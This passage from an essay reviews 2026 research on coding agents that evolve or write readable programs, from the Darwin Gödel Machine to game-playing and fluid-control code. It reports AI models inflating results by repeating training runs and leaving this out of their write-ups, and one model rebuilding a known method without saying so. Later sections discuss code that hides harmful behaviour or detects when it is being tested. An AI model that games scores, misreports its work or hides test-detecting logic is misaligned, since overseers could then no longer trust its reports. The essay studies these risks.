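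The Darwin Gödel Machine records a purpose for each change, because every new version starts with a description of the feature to add. Its agents are therefore partly written, by the definition used for spam filters. But the system keeps any new agent that works and uses scores to choose which agents to modify next. It never checks whether the stated purpose explains an improvement. Stockfish's developers likewise couldn't tell from a new rule's wins whether their reason for adding it was right, but they could discuss their reasons with one another.

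*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines how code changes during such searches. It covers 121 runs of 100 steps each, by four systems on 16 problems in mathematics and competitive programming. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines the search added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The final program usually descended from the first in only four to six steps, so most attempts contributed nothing to it.

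The most common edit was adjusting numbers. In the mathematics problems, a typical program ended with a third more lines than it started with, but 70 percent more numerical constants. A reader can see that a program multiplies a distance by 0.37 but, as with the points in SpamAssassin, may find no reason for 0.37 except that it scored better than 0.36.

Much of the improvement came from changing the constants in the programs. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of the runs and let a standard optimizer adjust their constants, with only 24 tests for each program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the adjusted program matched or beat the best program from the entire run. Some structural changes also helped. Changing the algorithm, making the code more efficient or bringing in an outside library improved the score more often than the typical edit.

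An agent can also write far more readable code than anyone will read. AI Central describes a programmer who had Claude translate the compiler for the language TypeScript into another language. The new version has 1.3 million lines and passes all 181,711 of the tests that came with it, but the programmer has never read it. At ten lines a minute, reading it would take

$$\frac{1{,}300{,}000}{10\times60\times8}\approx270\text{ working days}$$

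If a long search produced a new AI program of that size, people couldn't check it against an original, as they can with a translation. Zhang and colleagues warn that agents that repeatedly modify themselves could develop logic too complex for people to follow. Their archive does record the changes that led to each agent, so a reader can go through them one at a time. That would help less if the program's parts had all come to depend on one another, as in Thompson's circuit.

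### When the scorer rewards the wrong thing

Even when a search produces a readable program, it may have chosen that program using a bad test. In competitive programming, Pelleriti and colleagues' systems could see their results on public tests but not on the private ones that decide the final score. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of the problems they were scored on, improving on the public tests without a matching improvement on the private ones. On one problem, a system improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another system gained 1,606.

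Even a sound test can exaggerate progress when a search picks the best of many results. The best agent found by the Darwin Gödel Machine scored 38.0 percent on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but 30.7 percent on the full set. The first agent scored about 14 percent on both. Luck can easily raise a score on 50 tasks by six or seven points, and the highest of many scores is more likely to be one that luck raised.

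*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes AI models that exploited this effect. The research group Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way to train language models. When the models made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better results. Suppose a useless method scores 60 on average, and luck typically moves a run up or down by 1 point. The best of ten runs will then score about 61.5, which looks like a small improvement. Both models recognized in their reasoning that the repetitions would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeated runs only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

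The experiment otherwise directly tested whether AI can take over the second part of Clune's programme. It compared the models' methods with one that people had recently published, in which a language model learns from its own mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable 5 had seen the published method. Each started from a strong older method and had 3,000 hours of processor time. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, but it also made training slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent after allowing for the slowdown and leaving out the lucky repetitions. Sol's idea also seems to have come from existing work. Fable 5's method didn't help.

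Newer models that had probably read about the human method in training still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method, but didn't say so in its report. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. So these models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and says agents do better where success is easy to verify.

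Owen and Bye tested only one invention, and they compared the models with a published success rather than with a group of researchers who had the same budget. Most researchers in such a group might have failed too. Owen and Bye also think the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

In the same month, AI models found the new algorithms for 3-SAT, so they can invent methods that experts had missed. A difference in scoring may explain some of the contrast. A proof checker can confirm in one run that an algorithm works, and repeating the check won't make a wrong proof pass. Measuring the value of a new training method requires long, expensive experiments whose results vary by chance, and a search for an AGI would have to rely on many of them.

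## Plain-code AI: a proposal and the experiments with coding agents

A coding agent that can translate a 1.3-million-line compiler might also be able to write an AI as ordinary code. People could then read the code instead of a network's weights. Segerie and Gédéon proposed building AI systems this way in *Constructability* (2024). In 2026, several groups had coding agents write programs that play games or control simulated machines, and many of these programs matched or beat trained networks.

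### An AI built from pull requests

Segerie and Gédéon would start with a simple program and have a language model propose each new feature or correction as a pull request, a proposed change that others review before it is added to the code. Automatic tests would check the part that changed, language models would review the code, and the program would run in a simulation, where mistakes do little harm. People would audit the whole program before releasing it.

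In plain-code AI, a single error changes a few lines of code, whereas in training it can change every weight slightly. The code's history also shows when and why each change was made. One example in the proposal is a program that scores job applications and has learned to mark women down. A reviewer could find the rule responsible and delete it without retraining anything.

Where plain code proved too hard, they would allow small networks with narrow tasks. They also preferred many specialised programs to a single general one, so a household robot might have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog. Although their title refers to plainly coded AGIs, they wrote in the discussion under the post that a fully autonomous AGI would be too dangerous even if people could read its code.

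The language model that writes the code would still be grown. Segerie and Gédéon thought that only training could currently produce a model that programs well enough, and that nobody could guarantee its safety. They would therefore confine it to a laboratory and release only code that had passed the audit. This would require an international agreement to keep powerful models confined, which they admitted seemed very unstable.

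They didn't expect the amount of code to write to be a problem. They cited a forecast that by 2030 one developer could run enough copies of a model to do 1.8 million years of human work, about three times what they estimated it would take to write all of Google's code. But if people needed one hour to review every ten hours of that work, the review would take them 180,000 years, so AI would have to do most of the reviewing too.

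Segerie and Gédéon were less sure whether anything except a large network can be general. They called this question "non-connectionism scalability". A connectionist system, such as a neural network, is made of many simple connected units. The alternative is a system of separate parts that people can explain. In favour of the alternative, they cited Stockfish's progress before 2020 and Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 after about 100 person-years of work. But they conceded that writing a better Go player than AlphaZero might be much harder than writing all of Google's code.

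One reader remarked that people already do this on a small scale whenever they ask an AI to write a search pattern that replaces a trained classifier. The result is a rule like the hand-written ones in SpamAssassin.

### A flower recogniser made of parts

Segerie and Gédéon tried part of the method on photographs of flowers, mostly daisies, from ImageNet. They described a flower as a head, a leaf and a stem, and the head as petals and a disc. A program cut the photographs into pieces. They had hoped that language models would sort the pieces, but the models were too unreliable, so they did it by hand. Then they trained a tiny network for each part:

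| Network | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Petal | 960 | about 90% |
| Disc | 960 | about 90% |
| Leaf | 960 | about 90% |
| Stem | 960 | about 90% |
| Flower head, from petal and disc | 25 | 85% |
| Whole flower, from head, leaf and stem | 25 | 76% |
| One ordinary network for the whole task | 1,000 | 92% |

Half of the test photographs showed the flower, so guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time. The recogniser made of parts was wrong on 24 percent of photographs and the ordinary network on 8 percent. The recogniser made of parts had nearly four times as many weights in total as the ordinary network.

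The recogniser's advantage was that people could replace one part at a time. When Segerie and Gédéon swapped the petal network for another they had trained separately, accuracy hardly changed. Thompson's evolved circuit had no parts that anyone could swap like this. Segerie and Gédéon could also see which part was at fault when the recogniser failed. In one photograph, the disc detector failed although the petal detector worked.

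All six parts were trained networks, so the prototype tests whether people can divide up a task like this, but doesn't show that plain code can recognise a flower. The descriptions may also grow too large. The researchers had the language model Claude write descriptions of other objects. In one, for example, company details and safety warnings make up a posted sign, which is a clue to a temporary fence. Claude added to the description with each new photograph, so it grew in proportion to the number of photographs. Cyc's developers had the same problem when describing common sense.

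### How a coding agent mastered Breakout

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes a much more successful experiment. Weng maintained software that runs games for AI research and wanted to test it using few resources. He asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write game-playing programs made only of rules. Its first attempt at Breakout was mediocre. He then told the agent to record every trial, watch videos of its failures, revise the rules and check that the new version could still do what the old one could. He calls this process heuristic learning.

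In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The agent's program predicts where the ball will come down. If the ball is at $(x,y)$ and moves by $(v_x,v_y)$ each step, it will reach the height of the paddle at

$$x_{\text{land}}=x+v_x\,\frac{y_{\text{paddle}}-y}{v_y}$$

with a correction if it hits a side wall first. A ball that is 60 pixels above the paddle and falls 3 pixels per step will land in 20 steps. If it also moves 2 pixels to the right per step, it will land 40 pixels further right.

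This program scored 387 and then stopped improving. It never missed the ball, but the ball had settled into a loop where it hit no more bricks. The agent looked at the video and found the loop. It added a rule that takes effect after 1,024 steps without a point and moves the paddle's target 12 pixels to one side, then 12 to the other, then 6 to each side. The ball then hits a different part of the paddle, bounces away at a different angle and leaves the loop. With this rule, the program scored 507.

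The next fault was in how the program handled fast balls that had already dropped to the level of the paddle. It aimed at the point the ball would reach six steps later, so the paddle ran too far ahead. The agent reduced the six steps to three for fast balls. For a ball moving 4 pixels sideways per step, the program now aimed 12 pixels ahead instead of 24. The score rose to 839.

Many further changes made no difference. The last 25 points came mainly from cancelling the sideways shift when the ball neared the paddle late in the game, because the shift had been making the paddle miss. The final version scored the maximum of 864 in all three of its test games. It read the positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory, but the agent later adapted it to work from the picture alone.

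Weng also had the agent control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with eight motors. The agent first wrote a gait based on regular waves, which scored about 2,300 on average, and then added corrections for balance and direction, which brought the average to about 3,160. Next it added planning, so that at every step the program tries dozens of small variations on the gait in a copy of the physics simulator and makes the first move of the best one. This raised the average to about 6,000, in the range of trained networks. Like Stockfish's search, the method works because the program can calculate exactly what each move will do, which isn't possible for a real robot because there is no exact copy of the world to test moves in.

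### Why rule systems used to fail

Weng thinks people gave up on many rule systems because they took too much work to maintain. Someone adds a rule for one case and breaks another, then adds an exception to fix that, and eventually no one dares to delete anything. A coding agent can rerun every old test after each change, which would take a person far too long. The agent also has to simplify the code from time to time, because a program that only grows eventually becomes too tangled even for the agent to maintain. In his view, length matters less than how much the parts depend on one another, so 500 well-separated lines can be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect each other.

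This fits Graham's experience with spam, where every stricter rule flagged more good mail. It explains less about Cyc. A game gives the agent a score within minutes of a change, but Lenat's team had no score for common sense, so even if the rules had been easier to maintain, they wouldn't have known which ones were still missing.

To see whether Breakout was a lucky choice, Weng ran the agent without supervision on 57 Atari games. It made six attempts at each game, three using the picture and three using the game's memory, and he did not let it read the games' source code. On a scale where 1 is the human level, the median score after about 10 million steps was 0.81 for programs that used the picture and 0.59 for those that used memory. Two versions of PPO, a standard way to train networks by reward, reached 0.88 and 0.92. The agent's programs were well ahead after the first million steps,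 but the networks caught up.

The agent did poorly on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player must do many things in the right order before earning any points. Its best program scored 400 points by replaying a fixed route of 86 moves, almost without reacting to what happened on the screen. Weng concluded that some tasks need programs that can plan, remember and recover from mistakes, and that such programs are hard to build from simple if-then rules. He also couldn't imagine an agent solving ImageNet in plain Python without a neural network. He would rather combine networks with code, using small networks to recognise objects and rules to decide what to do about them.

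### Programs written from the source code of a world

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, read the source code of each game or simulator, which defines what every action does and what earns reward. The agent wrote a program, tested it and revised it. When the finished program played, it received only the information given to the trained networks.

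In one battle from the strategy game StarCraft, the program controls Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and Zealots, which fight at close range. The enemy also has Zealots. The program makes a Stalker retreat when an enemy Zealot comes within 2.8 units of distance, or within 5.7 if the Stalker has just fired. Otherwise the Stalker shoots. The program's own Zealots all attack the same target. The program won every test battle, while a network trained with the QMIX method won about 6 percent.

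The agent's programs beat model-free reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from reward without predicting the results of its actions, on 15 of 16 tasks. They also needed much less practice. The table gives the number of steps each method took to reach a set standard:

| Task | Fastest trained network | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey: fetch a key, open a door | 400,000 | 1,789 |
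| Three Stalkers against five Zealots | 1,617,569 | 19,409 |
| Land a spacecraft without wind | 1,100,000 | 20,316 |
| Walk on two legs | 633,333 | 529,773 |

The DoorKey network was trained with DreamerV3, a method that learns to predict its world and trains partly on those predictions. The coding agent needed about 1/224 as many steps as DreamerV3. On two-legged walking, it still needed five-sixths as many, and DreamerV3 eventually walked better.

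The agents' access to the source code explains little of this success. Zhang and colleagues repeated the 16 tasks with agents given only a task description and the software's public instructions, and these agents beat the model-free networks on the same 15 tasks. Access to the code did help on some harder tasks, such as two-legged walking, where it raised the average score from 236 to 296. It also helped in a maze of four rooms, because the code specifies that each inner wall has exactly one gap. Once a program has detected the gap, it can treat the rest of the wall as solid. This access reduced the average number of moves from 34.4 to 28.4.

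The step counts also leave out what the agent had learned beforehand. GPT-6 Astra had learned about keys and doors from text, and probably about these popular test problems too, while a new network starts DoorKey with no information about keys. The comparison shows that the agent needs little new practice, but not how much experience the finished program took in total.

Zhang and colleagues also tested tasks in which the agent couldn't try anything out and had to work from recordings of earlier attempts. On the usual scale, random behaviour scores 0 and an expert about 100:

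| Recorded tasks | Best trained method | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a ball through a maze | 62.0 | 176.9 |
| Walk a four-legged robot through a maze | 63.0 | 71.7 |
| Operate a kitchen | 54.4 | 90.2 |
| Run and hop | 80.6 | 59.9 |
| Use a robot hand | 34.8 | 17.4 |

The programs did well on tasks that are mostly a route or a sequence of steps, and badly on tasks that depend on exactly how hard to push each joint at each moment. The agent evidently had trouble writing rules for that kind of control.

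For one of the running tasks, the agent didn't write rules for the gait at all. It used a statistical method called kernel ridge regression, which calculates the action for a situation $s$ from recorded situations $s_i$:

$$a(s)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(s,s_i)$$

The function $k$ is large when two situations are similar, and a fitting procedure chooses the numbers $\alpha_i$ to reproduce the recorded actions. The agent had 10,000 recorded steps to use. The formula scored 41.0, almost the same score as the runs it imitated. Anyone can read the formula, but the robot's movements depend on the fitted numbers, and nobody can say what each number is for.

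### Controlling a liquid film

In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) had agents write programs to control simulated fluids in 13 problems. The agents got the same number of simulation steps as the trained networks they were compared with, and couldn't look inside the simulator or run copies of it to see ahead. The best programs beat the best trained network on eight problems, matched it on two and lost on three. The main agent cost about $12 per problem.

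In one problem, a thin film of liquid runs down a surface and forms waves, which five jets have to flatten. The sensors are upstream, so a jet that reacts immediately acts before the wave arrives. The agent's program stores a description of each wave and uses it eleven steps later. The description is

$$\sigma=\mu-0.585\,s+0.922\,\kappa-0.228\,\ell$$

where $\mu$ is the average flow above normal, $s$ the slope of the wave, $\kappa$ its curvature and $\ell$ the flow at its far end. An engineer can see why the program needs a delay and why the shape of the wave matters. The exact numbers have no such explanation, like the constants that Pelleriti and colleagues found in evolved programs, and Garnier and colleagues warn against treating them as physics. When the agent adapted the program to ten jets, it kept this structure and changed a few numbers, for instance shortening the delay to eight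 steps.

A program for reducing drag on a cylinder goes further in this direction. It multiplies the sensor readings by what Garnier and colleagues call a "learned vector", a list of numbers that resembles a very small network.

### A competition against people's programs

Tsinghua University in Beijing holds an annual contest in which people write programs to play a new game. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) entered coding agents in 12 past contests, against 1,920 archived programs by human contestants. An agent could play 128 practice matches and have its program ranked against the whole field 16 times, and its best ranking counted.

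The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 working in Claude Code, came first in six games. None of the seven agents came first in the other six, where their best results ranged from second to fifteenth place. The agents had an advantage because they could repeatedly adjust their programs against opponents that no longer changed.

In the game Dorado, players mine gold to recruit and improve heroes. An agent using the model GLM-5.3 started in 41st place. It found that its program counted dead miners as still working and sent several miners to a mine that yielded no more gold to two miners than to one. Fixing both problems and tracking when mines opened brought it to 14th place. It then spent its upgrades on two heroes instead of spreading them out, and rose to third. A later rule about counterattacks took it to second. Other ideas that probably seemed equally sensible dropped it back below 40th place,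 and it had to undo them.

The agents mostly did worse in games with longer rules. They came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules and only one of the six with the longest. But long rules can't be the only difficulty. By the same measure, the rules of Go are less than half as long as those of the simplest contest game, yet nobody found a good hand-written method for judging Go positions.

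More attempts helped less than one might expect from Weng's explanation. Yang and colleagues gave GLM-5.3 three times the budget on four games where it was stuck. It improved on two, stayed where it was on the other two and didn't come first in any. On one of these games, Miracle, it rose from 26th place to 15th when it studied other players' matches instead of its own. A shortage of good ideas seems to have held it back more than a shortage of time to maintain the old ones.

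### The general ability is still in the agent

Each of these programs is good at only one thing. Zhang and colleagues took a program that always got through an 8 × 8 grid with moving obstacles and ran it on a 6 × 6 grid with random starting positions, where it succeeded 15 percent of the time. The agent then revised the code once, without playing, and the new version always succeeded. So the ability to adapt the program was in GPT-6 Astra's weights, not in the program itself.

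Even the agent's revisions didn't always work. After one revision, its program for a StarCraft battle of eight soldiers against nine won 94 percent of battles of ten against eleven, but only 14 percent of five against six and none of 27 against 30.

A narrow program can still outperform a much more general model at its task. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write a program for each of 16 one-player text games. The programs averaged 0.870 points out of 1, while the larger GPT-5.2 averaged 0.844 when it played the games directly. GPT-5.2 did better on five games and the programs on three, with eight ties. The programs cost almost nothing to run, whereas the tests with GPT-5.2 cost about $640. Lou and colleagues left out two-player games because a program that has to reason about what an opponent will do is much harder to write.

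A large collection of narrow programs can handle only the tasks that somebody has foreseen, unless it includes the agent, which is a grown system. This limit would remain even if Segerie and Gédéon answered that they never wanted one general program, only such a collection. To replace the agent, someone would have to write in plain code a program that understands a new task and writes a program for it, which none of these experiments attempted. A reader of the post proposed the more modest test of reproducing in plain code a small language model that writes children's stories. This would bear on the open question about large networks much more directly than another game would.

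### Did anyone write these programs?

Code can count as written even when a grown model produced it, just as OS/360 counts as written although evolution produced its programmers. The rule that breaks Breakout's loops counts as written under the definition used for spam filters, because the agent found the loop first and then added a rule to end it. The running program also contains fitted numbers, which are grown.

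Many programs fall between these. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to propose changes to programs that land a spacecraft, and an evolutionary search kept the best scorers. After about 200 calls to the model, the best program had 59 lines. At high altitude, for example, it fires the main engine if the craft is falling too fast, and then corrects any tilt. It landed successfully 70 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a PPO network, though the network had the higher average score. The agent that Zhang and colleagues used later did much better at this task.

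Anyone can follow how this lander works, even though a search found it. Thompson's search made blind changes to a chip, whereas the changes to the lander came from GPT-4o, which had learned from programs that people write for others to read. In the most successful version of the lander search, GPT-4o also had to give a reason for each change.

Such reasons may be wrong. When Anthropic's researchers studied how a model adds, the model's explanation of its method didn't match its calculation. But people can test a reason given for a program by removing the part it refers to. Garnier and colleagues did this with a program that reduced drag in a turbulent channel by nearly 40 percent, compared with about 30 percent for the best network. The program measures how far the flow at each point of the wall differs from the average. When the researchers replaced this difference with the absolute flow,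 performance collapsed, which supports the explanation that the program depends on the differences. To test a trained network this way, researchers would first have to find the relevant part.

### What innocent-looking code can hide

Even if people can follow every line, they may miss what an author wants to conceal. A reader of Segerie and Gédéon's post brought up the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write harmful code in the language C that looks innocent. A simple trick is

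`if (user = ADMIN)`

In C, two equals signs compare values and a single one changes the value on the left, so this line makes every user an administrator. A reviewer may misread it as a check on whether the user is an administrator. A reviewer who notices the single equals sign can't tell whether the author was malicious or mistyped. The reader concluded that people can fully guard against hidden behaviour only if they can guard against all bugs.

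The same reader suggested that this might be possible under very strict coding rules, like those of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. These rules require every loop to have a maximum number of repetitions that a tool can confirm. They forbid functions from calling themselves and programs from requesting more memory after starting up. An automatic tool can work out far more about such a program than about an ordinary one. A rule against single equals signs in conditions would also prevent the trick above.

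Strict rules restrict the form of the code much more than its content. The fitted formula for the running robot could satisfy all of them, since it needs only one loop of known length, and it would be as hard to understand as before. Zhang and colleagues' StarCraft program checks whether its list of observations has exactly 136 entries to identify which battle it is in, and then applies special rules for that battle. This check is harmless and is explained in a comment beside the line. But an untrustworthy author could use a similar check to detect whether the program is being tested, and no limit on loops would prevent that.

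Machine-checked proofs, like those for the agent-written security software, can rule out particular kinds of harm if someone states exactly what the program must never do. Segerie and Gédéon wanted to avoid proofs because they expected readable code to be far easier to produce. They relied on tests and on reviews by people and language models, and one of them mainly pictured the same model doing all the reviews. A model that misses a trick when it writes the code may well miss it again when reviewing.

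They also adopted the working hypothesis that the model wouldn't systematically deceive them, but planned to confine it because they couldn't be sure it was safe. If the hypothesis is wrong, the reviewers will be looking for hidden behaviour in code written by a model that may be a better programmer than they are.
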